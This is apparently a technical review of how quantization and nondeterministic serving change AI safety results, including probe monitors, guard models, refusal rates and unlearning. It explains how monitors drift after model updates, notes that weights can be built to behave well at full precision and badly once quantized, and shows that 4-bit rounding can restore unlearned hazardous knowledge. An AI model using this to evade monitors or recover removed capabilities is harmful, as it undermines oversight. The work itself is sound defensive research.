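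Once the text of a reply had changed, the cause made little difference to how often the verdict flipped. The flip rate on changed replies was between 12.5 and 15.8 percent for every change of format or batch size that produced any. The serving configuration affects how often the model writes something different, and the new text determines the verdict.

Even the low rate on matching replies may overstate the noise in the monitor. Khatri compared tokens at only four positions, so two replies could differ at the seventh token, agree again at the tenth and still count as matching. The probes' accuracy on matching replies also fell from 94.6 percent at the prompt to 87.7 percent at the 20th token, which suggests that more scores lay close to the threshold.

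More precise arithmetic inside the probe would therefore prevent few of these flips. Making the model's replies reproducible, for example with batch-invariant decoding, would prevent many more. Khatri also suggests running the finished reply through the model again in a fixed configuration before applying the probe. The same reply then always gets the same verdict, although different replies to the same prompt can still get different verdicts.

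The 12.9 percent figure doesn't carry over directly to a monitor that looks for harmful replies. Khatri's probes were applied to generated text, but their task was to classify the original review or message. Its correct label never changed, so whenever two runs gave different labels, one was wrong. A harm monitor should give different results if one run produces dangerous instructions and the other a refusal. In that case the monitor has worked and the model is unstable. An evaluator can separate monitor instability from model instability by first scoring one saved set of replies in both configurations, then scoring the replies that each configuration generates.

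Measuring only accuracy would have missed most of these changes. At the 20th token, accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 percentage points, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that flipped.

### Old probes on a quantized model

Khatri did not test quantized models, and a probe trained on the original model may misclassify a quantized model's activations. Duan (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, using linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The four safety tasks were to detect harmful prompts, detect high-stakes situations, detect personal information, and distinguish requests a model should refuse from safe ones that only sound dangerous. Duan trained the probes on the bfloat16 models, froze them, and applied them after twelve kinds of model update.

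The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful prompt, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For comparison, the table includes LoRA and QLoRA, which applies LoRA fine-tuning to a model already quantized to 4 bits.

| Update to the model | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
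|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit, bitsandbytes library | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0 |
| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization alone did little damage to the old probes, while fine-tuning often made them much worse. This is probably because quantization methods are designed to keep each layer's output close to the original, and fine-tuning is not. QLoRA looks worse than LoRA, but the comparison is uneven because Duan's QLoRA models all received safety training, whereas the LoRA group also included general and privacy training. The GPTQ, AWQ and 8-bit activation results come only from Qwen.

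The information a probe needs usually survived fine-tuning. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, learns a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped values. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this restored at least half of the lost AUC or brought the probe's AUC back above 0.70.

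Smaller models may be more sensitive to quantization. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts on two sizes of Qwen2.5. On the 7-billion-parameter model, quantization to 8 or 4 bits lowered the average AUC by at most 0.003. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell by 0.023 at 8 bits and 0.036 at 4 bits, mostly because of a drop in one of the six layers monitored.

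Bakker and Louizos reduced the loss on the smaller model to 0.003 with a different kind of probe. It describes each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of example prompts, and combines all six layers. When the probe used the same angles from only one layer at a time, the loss was 0.023 to 0.026. Most of the benefit at low precision therefore seems to come from combining layers, so that one damaged layer matters less.

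A probe's verdicts can change after quantization even if its AUC doesn't. Suppose three harmful prompts score 3, 4 and 5, three harmless ones score 0, 1 and 2, and the threshold is 2.5. If quantization lowers every score by 1, the AUC stays at 1, but the first harmful prompt now scores 2 and gets through. Both studies compared AUC before and after quantization, so their reassuring results apply mainly to how the probe ranks prompts. An operator who keeps the old threshold has to check separately that it still suits the new scores.

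A probe's AUC can also stay high while the probe misses more harmful prompts at the strict thresholds that real services need. Across all of Duan's updates, the harmfulness probes' AUC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. Two-thirds of those tests involved fine-tuning, so quantization alone would probably cause smaller losses.

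A probe can still detect a dangerous request when the model fails to refuse it. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, point out that a model may recognise a dangerous request internally and still answer it, and that one can't tell from its text alone whether recognition or refusal failed. They compared bfloat16, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of six models by examining the words each model was ready to use just before it replied, and found that the effects varied with the level of quantization.

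*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) reports an extreme example. A version of Llama fine-tuned to remove its restrictions complied with nearly all of 20 harmful requests, yet its activations still clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Fine-tuning caused this gap between detection and refusal, but quantization might cause a smaller one. Kadadekar found that the direction associated with refusal barely moved in quantized models that had lost many refusals. A working probe is therefore not evidence that a quantized model still refuses harmful requests, though it may provide useful protection if the model doesn't.

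### Probes in Gemini

Google has deployed activation probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them. The probes are applied to the user's input, not the model's reply, so two configurations would score the same text. Khatri found few flips in that case, but measured them in other models and on GPUs, while the Gemini team handled its activations on TPUs.

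The choice of threshold affects which requests' classifications rounding could change. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted error on a validation set, where a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. In the final test, the probe they selected for further study flagged 0.7 percent of short, harmless prompts. It missed 8.6 percent of short attacks and 42.5 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

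If the threshold splits the rewritten attacks 42.5 percent to 57.5 percent, it lies near the middle of their scores, and many of them probably score close to it. Very little ordinary traffic scores above the threshold. A small numerical change is therefore likely to flip the classification of a larger share of rewritten attacks than of ordinary requests, but ordinary requests are so much more numerous that they could still account for most of the flips.

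The effect of rounding noise also depends on how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. A simple linear probe averages them, and if rounding errors in different tokens are largely independent, most of the noise cancels. But averaging also dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long document. Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe missed 99 percent of attacks hidden in very long inputs. The probe they selected, which uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3 percent. Its score depends on far fewer tokens, so less of the rounding noise cancels. The better detection justifies the extra noise, but Khatri's flip rates may be too low for this design.

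Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe clears requests with scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a larger model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8 percent of requests to the larger model gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

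The cascade makes noise in the probe less important. A score that drifts across the lower threshold sends the request to the larger model, and the final verdict changes only if that model disagrees with the probe. Suppose the density is 0.01 per unit at each threshold, the scores differ by 0.03 on average, and the larger model overrules the probe on one in ten requests near either threshold. The flip rate is then

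2 × 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.00006

or 60 per million inputs, compared with 600 in the earlier example. However, the larger model can also change its own verdict between configurations. If it did so on 1 in 200 of the requests it received, a cascade that passed on 8 percent of traffic would gain another 400 flips per million. The larger model would then cause most of the instability, so an operator would need to test it as well as the probe.

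### Quantized guard models

A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model, and it answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Its verdict depends on which word has the higher logit, so the difference between the two logits acts as a score with a threshold at zero. In low-precision formats, this score can take fewer values. With bfloat16 logits between 16 and 32, and considering only the two words, a single rounding step raises the probability of "unsafe" from 50 percent to 53.1 percent, so thresholds of 51 and 53 percent would give identical verdicts.

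Developers have strong reasons to quantize guard models, because a guard adds computation to every request. An early example is Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a 4-bit model that Meta released in 2024 to run on phones. Meta reported that it moderated content about as well as the larger version it came from. Meta had also removed parts of the network and retrained it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantization. Similar overall scores also don't show how many individual verdicts changed, or on which requests.

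Image classifiers offer some indirect evidence about where such changes occur. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) rounded the weights of small networks that sort images into ten classes and compared the labels they gave before and after rounding. Kiselev also looked separately at the 20 percent of images on which the original network's two highest scores were closest. The last column of the table follows from the other two rates.

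| Weights | Changed labels, all images | Changed labels, closest 20% | Share of all changes in the closest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit | 3.4% | 16.9% | over 99% |
| 4-bit | 11.8% | 39.8% | 67% |
| 3-bit | 26.2% | 53.5% | 41% |

At 6 bits, almost every changed decision involved an image that was borderline for the original model. Coarser rounding also changed decisions on images with clearer scores. The threshold formula fails in the same way once the differences are too large for the band around the threshold to be narrow. A check of a mildly quantized guard model could therefore focus on inputs that the original scored near its threshold, but for a 4-bit guard this might miss a third of the changes.

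These rates are a poor guide to the rates in language models. The networks classified just over half of the images correctly, so near-ties were common, and many 4-bit language models use finer scale factors. At 8 bits, about 0.8 percent of labels changed. In a larger run on the full image set, 6-bit weights lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points but changed 5.3 percent of labels.

Quantizing activations as well as weights can do more damage, even at 8 bits. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) trained four kinds of network to classify breast abnormalities in X-rays as malignant or benign. They converted each to full int8 arithmetic, with fixed scale factors based on 500 sample images. The table shows averages over three training runs. F1 combines the share of cancers the network detects with the share of its malignant classifications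 that are correct.

| Network | Accuracy, float32 / int8 | AUC, float32 / int8 | F1, float32 / int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0% / 66.5% | 0.800 / 0.751 | 66.9 / 63.0 |
| VGG-16-BN | 72.4% / 70.3% | 0.784 / 0.768 | 65.7 / 62.2 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.5% / 68.5% | 0.784 / 0.721 | 65.1 / 51.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.7% / 65.3% | 0.772 / 0.732 | 61.3 / 23.7 |

The four networks were about equally accurate in float32 but lost very different amounts of performance in int8. ViT-B/16, the only transformer and so the closest in design to a language model, kept most of its AUC, but its F1 fell sharply. This happens when quantization shifts the scores and the threshold stays fixed. Results varied widely between its three training runs, so the average may exaggerate the usual loss. Wide ResNet-50 lost only one point of accuracy but had the largest fall in AUC. Kotla and Gomez suggest recalibrating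 both networks after quantization, which also makes sense for a guard model with a fixed threshold.

They also tested a way to find doubtful verdicts without knowing the correct answers. For each image, they compared the probabilities from the float32 and int8 versions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. When the similarity was below 0.8, the int8 networks were right only 26 to 45 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 74 percent otherwise.

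With only two classes, such a low similarity usually means that the verdict has flipped. The original ResNet-50 was right on about 70 percent of the low-similarity images and the int8 version on about 31 percent. These figures sum to about 100 percent, as they would if every verdict had flipped, so most of that network's flips replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. The figures for Wide ResNet-50 were 52 and 45 percent, so its flips introduced errors only slightly more often than they corrected them. Before switching to a quantized guard model, an operator could run both versions on the same unlabelled requests and have people review the disagreements.

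## When an evaluation result carries over to another numeric format

A developer who tests a model in bfloat16 and serves it in int8 may say that the test result "still holds" and mean one of three things. The served model may give identical outputs, token for token. It may use different words but get the same verdict on every test item, such as refusal or compliance. Or individual verdicts may change while the overall rate stays the same, within a margin the developer chose in advance. Identical outputs guarantee the same verdicts if the judge is consistent, and the same verdicts guarantee the same rate, but neither guarantee holds in reverse.

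### What each claim requires

| Claim | What has to match | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| "We can replay this incident" | Every token | The saved reply and the new one |
| "The model refuses every request on this list" | The verdict on each item | The two labels for each item |
| "The model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests" | The rate, within a margin | The two rates on the same prompts |

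An investigator who wants to know why a model gave one user dangerous instructions needs to reproduce the exact reply. Running the model in a different numeric format will probably change the reply, since even 8-bit versions reproduced only 7 to 35 percent of the original replies in Kaya's test. The investigator therefore has to restore the whole serving configuration as well as the weights.

An audit of individual requests carries over only if each request gets the same verdict in both formats. If the service samples its replies, one reply per request isn't enough to establish a verdict even in a single format. Larsen estimates that judging by a single reply misclassifies 7.6 percent of prompts, and that ten or more replies per prompt give 98 percent reliability.

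A refusal rate requires only the last kind of agreement to carry over to another numeric format. That kind is the easiest to achieve, but showing it still takes a carefully designed test.

### Testing for a shift

The best design gives both versions the same prompts and records the churn (the share of labels that changed in either direction) as well as the shift (the net change in the refusal rate). When the true shift is close to zero, the measured shift has a standard error of about √(churn / n), where n is the number of prompts. With 400 prompts and a churn of 10 percent, that is √(0.10 / 400), or 1.6 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval extends about 3 points either way. With two separate sets of 400 prompts and a model that refuses about half of them, the interval would extend 7 points either way. The paired interval is narrower because it excludes the variation caused by some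 prompts being more likely to be refused than others.

McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired labels, uses only the labels that changed. If the format has no net effect, each change is equally likely to go in either direction. Among 40 changed labels, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 13 would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time.

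Failing to find a significant shift doesn't establish that the result carries over, because a small test can miss a large shift. An equivalence test requires evidence that any shift is small. The developer chooses a margin before the test, and the result carries over only if the whole 90 percent interval for the shift lies inside it. Kaya used a margin of 5 points. For the 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B with a supplied opening, the interval from the judge model's labels was −3.0 to +3.0, which passed even though 18.5 percent of the labels had changed. For the same comparison, the interval from Kaya's smaller set of hand labels was −9.1 to +10.7, which is too wide to show a shift or to rule out one larger than the margin.

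If the true shift is zero, the number of prompts needed for an 80 percent chance of passing such a test is roughly

n ≈ 8.6 × churn / margin²

with the churn and margin written as fractions.

| Churn | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 170 prompts | 480 | 4,300 |
| 10% | 340 | 950 | 8,600 |
| 20% | 690 | 1,900 | 17,000 |

The right margin depends on how much harm extra failures would do. A margin of five percentage points may be acceptable for a model that answers half of a set of borderline requests, but if a model answers 2 percent of dangerous requests, the same margin would allow that rate to more than triple.

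When flips are rare, the developer needs many prompts to see even one. If prompts flip independently at 0.16 percent, Kadadekar's reviewed rate for batch-size changes, the developer needs about 1,900 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one flip. With 200 prompts, the chance is only 27 percent, so finding no flips would be unsurprising.

A comparison also needs a baseline, meaning a version that should behave just like the original. Kaya used 8-bit versions. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far developers can compress a small decision-making model, used the uncompressed float32 model, rerun with different batch sizes and row orders. If the baseline changes 9 percent of labels and a 4-bit version changes 10 percent, the 4-bit rounding has probably added few changes. An 8-bit baseline can't be used to test whether 8-bit serving is safe, so that test needs reruns of the uncompressed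 model.

A developer with many quantized versions of a model could use a quick screen to decide which to test first. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* proposes one, an index that measures how much quantization changes the opening words and length of a model's refusals. It flagged all ten of the audit's most worrying versions for direct safety testing and rated 23 of the 45 as low risk. Kadadekar chose the cutoffs using the same 45 versions, so the index would need recalibration before use elsewhere.

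### Equal accuracy and different answers

The difference between churn and shift became prominent in work on compression. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization schemes with 16-bit models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of answers changed between right and wrong. Only one scheme, GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, changed very few answers.

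Dutta and colleagues explained why gains and losses can balance on a multiple-choice test, even though each question has more wrong options than right ones. The margin between a model's two most probable options is smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more often. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, a 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B changed 5.0 percent of the original's correct answers and 13.2 percent of its incorrect ones.

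Suppose the original model answers 630 of 1,000 questions correctly. In the new format, about 32 correct answers become wrong, and 49 incorrect answers change. If a third of those 49 become correct by chance, the model gains 16 correct answers. The net loss is 16 questions, or 1.6 points, although 81 answers have changed. In practice, more than a third usually become correct, which brings the net loss closer to zero.

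This explanation doesn't carry over directly to refusal tests, because they have only two labels. A small numerical change affects only prompts near the boundary between refusing and complying, and about as many of these are likely to be on one side as on the other. A larger change also affects prompts further away. If the model refuses 95 percent of the test set, a larger change can remove far more refusals than it can add. Gains and losses that cancel out between two 16-bit formats may therefore not cancel out at 4 bits.

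The number of bits doesn't reliably predict the damage either. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, quantized Llama-3.1-405B in several ways and averaged its scores on six difficult benchmarks. The average fell by 1.3 points in FP8, 1.8 with 4-bit GPTQ and 12.1 with 8-bit SmoothQuant. The SmoothQuant version's score on one benchmark fell from 60 to 18, which may mean the conversion went wrong. The 70-billion-parameter model lost only 0.4 points with SmoothQuant. These are capability scores from GPUs, but they show why a result for one 8-bit version can't be assumed to hold for another.

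### Unlearning after 4-bit rounding

Sometimes the rate itself changes drastically. Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, such as private records, copyrighted books or hazardous information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding an unlearned model's weights to 4 bits can bring much of the data back.

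In one test, models were given the beginnings of passages from the Harry Potter novels and scored on how closely their continuations matched the real text. The table shows the scores for one unlearning method. The last row is for a control model trained without the novels.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
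| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

The unlearned model resembled the control at full precision and at 8 bits, but resembled the original model at 4 bits. With unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits. GPTQ and AWQ gave similar results to simple rounding.

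The explanation is the same as for the small fine-tuning adjustments that Sandha and colleagues lost in conversion. Unlearning uses very small updates to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200, so that 4-bit values are 25 apart and 8-bit values are about 1.6 apart. If unlearning lowers a weight from 30 to 27, both round to 25 at 4 bits, and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to 29.7 and 26.6. A few small changes survive at 4 bits because a weight near a rounding boundary can cross it. For example, a drop from 38 to 37 becomes a drop from 50 to 25.

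Zhang and colleagues proposed a fix that makes larger updates, but only to the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted data. When applied to the method in the table, the fix cut the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the 4-bit model's score on related knowledge it was supposed to keep, from 51.3 to 35.5. With another method, the fix reduced a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2 even at full precision.

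Later work suggests that the failure depends on the unlearning method. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) presents a method that heavily modifies a small subset of the weights. Rounding the resulting models to 4 bits restored a little of the unlearned knowledge in Llama-2-7B, changed nothing in Gemma-7B and made Qwen2-7B forget more. *KUDA* (2026) presents another method, and the unlearned knowledge did not consistently return at 8 or 4 bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge. Both papers evaluate their own methods, and neither guarantees that the unlearning would survive a different 4-bit conversion.

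How engineers assemble the served model also matters. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) trained small bfloat16 adapters on top of a 4-bit model and then simulated rounding the adapters to 4 bits. With the simplest unlearning method, this rounding raised accuracy on questions the model should have forgotten from 2.8 to 26.2 percent. When they merged the adapters into the main weights before converting the model to 4 bits, the forgotten answers did not come back.

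The claim that 8-bit rounding is harmless to unlearning is less convincing. At 8 bits, every model scored zero on questions about the material to be forgotten, including models that had forgotten almost nothing and answered around 60 percent of those questions at 16 and 4 bits. The 8-bit simulation, which used one scale factor for all the weights, probably broke the models. The Harry Potter results are better evidence that unlearning survives at 8 bits.

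Low scores can also be misleading after real quantization. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, examined 150 unlearned models and found that 4-bit rounding can lower text-overlap scores just by making the writing worse. The first row of the Harry Potter table shows such a drop, since the original model lost 14 points without having unlearned anything. A fair test therefore compares the quantized unlearned model with a quantized copy of the original.

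### Robustness and the number of bits

A model that passes a test at both a higher and a lower precision can still fail it at a precision in between. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed this for adversarial robustness in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* A classifier is adversarially robust on a given input if no small alteration of that input changes its answer.

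Rounding alone can produce the effect. The number 5/16, or 0.3125, rounds to 0.5 with one binary digit after the point, 0.25 with two and 0.375 with three (rounding ties up). A monitor that flags scores above 0.3 would flag this score with one or three digits but miss it with two.

Giacobbe and colleagues then built a tool that checks a quantized network using its exact integer arithmetic, and applied it to a small handwritten-digit classifier quantized to 6 to 10 bits. Methods that treat the network as if it computed with real numbers were often wrong about the quantized version, either reporting attacks that didn't work on it or missing attacks that did. These errors became more frequent as the number of bits fell.

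*On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) found that fewer bits tended to make another small digit classifier more robust to one standard attack. Results from networks this small are little evidence of how often a language model's safety would improve or worsen as precision changes. But the mathematical point applies to networks of any size, so a developer can't infer the result for FP8 from tests in bfloat16 and at 4 bits.

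Kaya cites work showing that an adversary can construct a model's weights so that the model behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

### The same open model from different providers

Customers often use an open model through a company that runs it for them. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026), a site where people compare chatbots, warns that some of its providers may serve versions at 8 bits or lower without clearly disclosing it.

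*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Their scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a general quality measure and 9.5 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, neither of which measures safety. The AIME gap is less striking than it looks, because the competition has only 30 problems and, among 19 services, some are likely to score unusually high or low by chance. Random variation with a standard deviation of 2.6 points would typically produce a range that wide.

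It is also hard to tell whether the numeric format caused a difference. *DiFR* tested five public services running Llama 3.1 8B by sending each the same 2,000 prompts with greedy decoding. Groq's result fell between the bfloat16 reference and a reference with an FP8 cache, which fits the near-bfloat16 service it advertised. A larger discrepancy could come from heavy quantization or from a different way of splitting text into tokens or formatting the conversation.

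*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that one statistical test flagged a Mistral service every time because its replies were missing a space at the start. Tests can also miss real changes of numeric format. On mathematics prompts, the paper's own test detected a 4-bit Llama model 53 percent of the time, an 8-bit Llama model 25 percent of the time, and an 8-bit Gemma model only 5 percent of the time.

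Model developers have begun checking the companies that host their models. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the developer of the Kimi models, describes a test suite that checks whether the model calls software tools correctly. The suite also includes long mathematical answers, because short benchmarks can hide the effects of quantization. A host could pass all of the published tests and still serve a version that refuses less often, so a developer that wants its safety results to apply to other companies' servers would need to add a refusal test.

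### Stating the format with the result

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for users to check that they are talking to an audited model. The audit runs on protected hardware that signs a record of which model it tested. If the full model doesn't fit on this hardware, the provider can have the hardware make a quantized copy, audit the copy, and present the result as a "valid approximation" for the full model.

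The signature proves that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, the 4-bit copy gave toxic replies to 2.4 percent of 500 prompts and the float16 model to 2.6 percent, or about 12 and 13 replies. These counts are too small to rule out a substantial relative difference. The copy also scored 51.4 percent on a knowledge test, while the float16 model scored 58.9 percent. To use the copy's safety result for the full model, the provider would need an equivalence test for each safety measure.

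Khan and Sohel propose a stricter rule for unlearning. A model passes only if its accuracy on the forgotten material stays below a fixed limit in every format it might be served in. They also recommend repeating the unlearning with at least three random seeds, because one method that nearly passed at 4 bits with the first seed did about twice as badly on average over three. A similar rule would suit refusals, with a maximum rate of harmful answers in each listed format. But the list can't cover every conversion that users of an open model might make.

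A safety result would be much easier to reuse if it came with a statement like this invented one: "The model refused 94 percent of 1,000 requests, with bfloat16 weights and activations, an FP8 cache and greedy decoding. An int8 version with per-token activation scales refused 93.4 percent. The 90 percent interval for the shift was −2.0 to +0.8 points, and 7 percent of labels changed." A reader could then see that the refusal rate carries over to the int8 version within 3 points, but that the list of refused requests does not, because 7 percent of the labels changed.

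### Int8 and bfloat16 on the same TPU

A direct test for TPUs would compare refusals or monitor verdicts from one model in int8 and bfloat16 on the same chip. Kadadekar and Khatri ran their comparisons on GPUs, and Kaya used an Apple computer. Of the TPU sources, Anthropic's postmortem gives no refusal rates, Google's int8 results on TPU v5e cover only training, and Kramár and colleagues did not measure how often switching formats changes a probe's verdicts.

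These sources support only an indirect estimate. Int8 weights with the same scale factors represent the same real values on any chip, so the mostly small shifts that researchers found with 8-bit weights elsewhere should be a fair guide to the effect of 8-bit weights on the TPU. The effect of 8-bit activations is harder to predict because it depends on how the TPU software sets their scales.

The experiment would be simple for anyone with access to the hardware. They would run the bfloat16 model at two batch sizes to measure how many labels change with batch size alone, then run the int8 model on the same prompts with the same compiler version. If about 10 percent of labels changed between the two formats, 950 prompts would give an 80 percent chance of confirming that the refusal rate stayed within 3 percentage points, assuming int8 had no real effect on it. Repeating the comparison on a GPU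 with the same int8 weights and scale factors would show whether GPU results are a good guide to TPU results.

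## Methods for making results reproducible, and their costs

A developer who wants a safety result to hold on the live service can reduce the numerical differences between the tested and served systems, repair the behaviour those differences damage, or test the served system directly. Methods that reduce the differences increase the computing time of the requests they cover by anywhere from less than 1 percent to a factor of 13.

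### Fixing the order of additions

Batch-invariant kernels add up a request's numbers in the same order no matter how many other requests the server is handling. Thinking Machines Lab wrote one for each operation that contains long sums. Its normalisation kernel keeps each token's sum on a single core even when other cores are idle, and its matrix multiplication kernel uses one configuration for every batch size.

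Attention is harder, because a single core would take too long to compute the sum for a long conversation. The batch-invariant kernel still splits the sum, but it fixes the size of the pieces instead of letting their number depend on the load. If each piece holds 256 tokens, a 1,000-token conversation is always split into three full pieces and one of 232.

These kernels can also make random sampling repeatable. In the SGLang engine, LMSYS attached a seed to each request and generated the random draws from it, so the same prompt and seed should give the same reply. But Xin and colleagues found that the seeded replies changed in all 20 of their test cases when one other request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling. Operators whose traffic mixes sampling methods should therefore test repeatability on that mix.

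Thinking Machines Lab's first batch-invariant kernels more than doubled the time needed to generate 1,000 short replies with Qwen3-8B, from 26 seconds with standard kernels to 55 seconds. Improving the attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds. Slowdowns measured since then have varied widely.

| Test | Deterministic mode | Time relative to standard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU (Thinking Machines Lab) | vLLM, improved version | 1.6 times |
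| Qwen3-8B, one GPU (LMSYS) | SGLang | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one GPU (Xin and colleagues) | SGLang | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| 30- and 70-billion-parameter models, four GPUs (Xin and colleagues) | SGLang | 1.6 to 6.3 times |
| The same models and GPUs (Xin and colleagues) | vLLM | 2.8 to 10.3 times |

The first three rows measure the time for whole replies, and the last two measure the time per output token. The highest figures come from overloaded servers, where requests spent much of their time waiting in a growing queue. Even so, the slowdown seems to be greater for large models spread over several GPUs than for small ones. LMSYS recommended its 2025 version mainly for debugging, but SGLang's documentation now lists production among the uses.

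Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, is much faster than the engines' deterministic modes, which keep one conservative kernel for each operation. But many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and the batch affects the result only because the engine uses it to choose among them. Detent holds constant the few values that this choice depends on. It took 4 to 17 percent longer per output token than the standard engines.

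Detent's frozen settings have to suit the traffic. With settings tuned for chat, the 30-billion-parameter model took 4.2 times as long on one workload of long documents as it did with the right settings, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds. New settings can also change the replies, so an operator who retunes the server can no longer assume that it will reproduce earlier replies.

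### What a fixed order leaves unfixed

Even with batch-invariant kernels, results can differ between chips and between number formats, because chips can group products differently inside their multiplication units and formats round differently. For example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 in bfloat16 but the correct 258 in float16.

These methods also work only on certain hardware. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, the engine's batch-invariant mode is still in beta and runs on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. The page does not list TPUs, so an operator of TPUs would need another implementation.

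A fixed batch size doesn't help if a kernel gives different results on repeated runs. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found such a case on an NVIDIA H100. With the default attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, Qwen3-8B gave different replies to the same prompt even when it processed that prompt alone. At the 280th step, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single bfloat16 step, and the top two tokens swapped places. The replies became identical once the researchers disabled that kernel.

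### Protecting selected requests

Often only a few requests need to be repeatable, such as those in an audit, but making them so can slow the whole batch. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) reported that an SGLang server handling 11 ordinary requests produced a combined 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic reply, the combined speed fell to about 415.

Their alternative generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then replays the most recent ones in a window of fixed size. Because the window has the same shape each time, the kernels always add numbers in the same order. If the replay gives the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. Otherwise it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half the requests needed no correction.

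Xin and colleagues compared Detent with a rival system, LLM-42, on Llama-3.1-8B. LLM-42's typical response time was 15 to 20 percent longer than Detent's when 2 percent of requests had to be deterministic, and about four to five times as long when all of them had to be. They also report that LLM-42 was up to 2.6 percent faster in bulk processing of long documents when no more than a fifth of the requests were deterministic.

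Qi and colleagues instead keep the batch's shape constant. In their main version, every prompt occupies a row of fixed width, and the batch always has the same number of rows. A 150-token prompt, for example, might be padded with 42 positions to fill a 192-token row. The ordinary kernels then perform the same operations whatever the other rows contain. This method took less than 1 percent longer than standard batching in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and ran about 2.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Results are no longer guaranteed to be reproducible if the operator changes the number of rows.

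With selective protection, the operator has to decide which requests to protect before knowing which will need investigating. If a user reports a dangerous reply that came from the ordinary fast kernels, replaying the request in deterministic mode may produce a different reply.

### Computing in float32

More precise arithmetic shrinks rounding differences so that they rarely change a token, and it can work across different chips. LayerCast, by Yuan and colleagues, stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to float32 one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. LayerCast used 34 percent less memory than a full float32 model, and fewer than 3.4 percent of replies diverged across the tested configurations.

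The main drawback is slower computation. Yuan and colleagues estimated that full float32 takes about twice as long as bfloat16, but Zhu and colleagues measured 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per token with LayerCast. Modern chips have fast multiplication units for 16-bit inputs. On an H100, those units multiply bfloat16 numbers almost 15 times as fast as the chip multiplies float32 numbers. The slowdown could be similar on a TPU, since its matrix units take bfloat16 inputs by default, but these tests used only GPUs.

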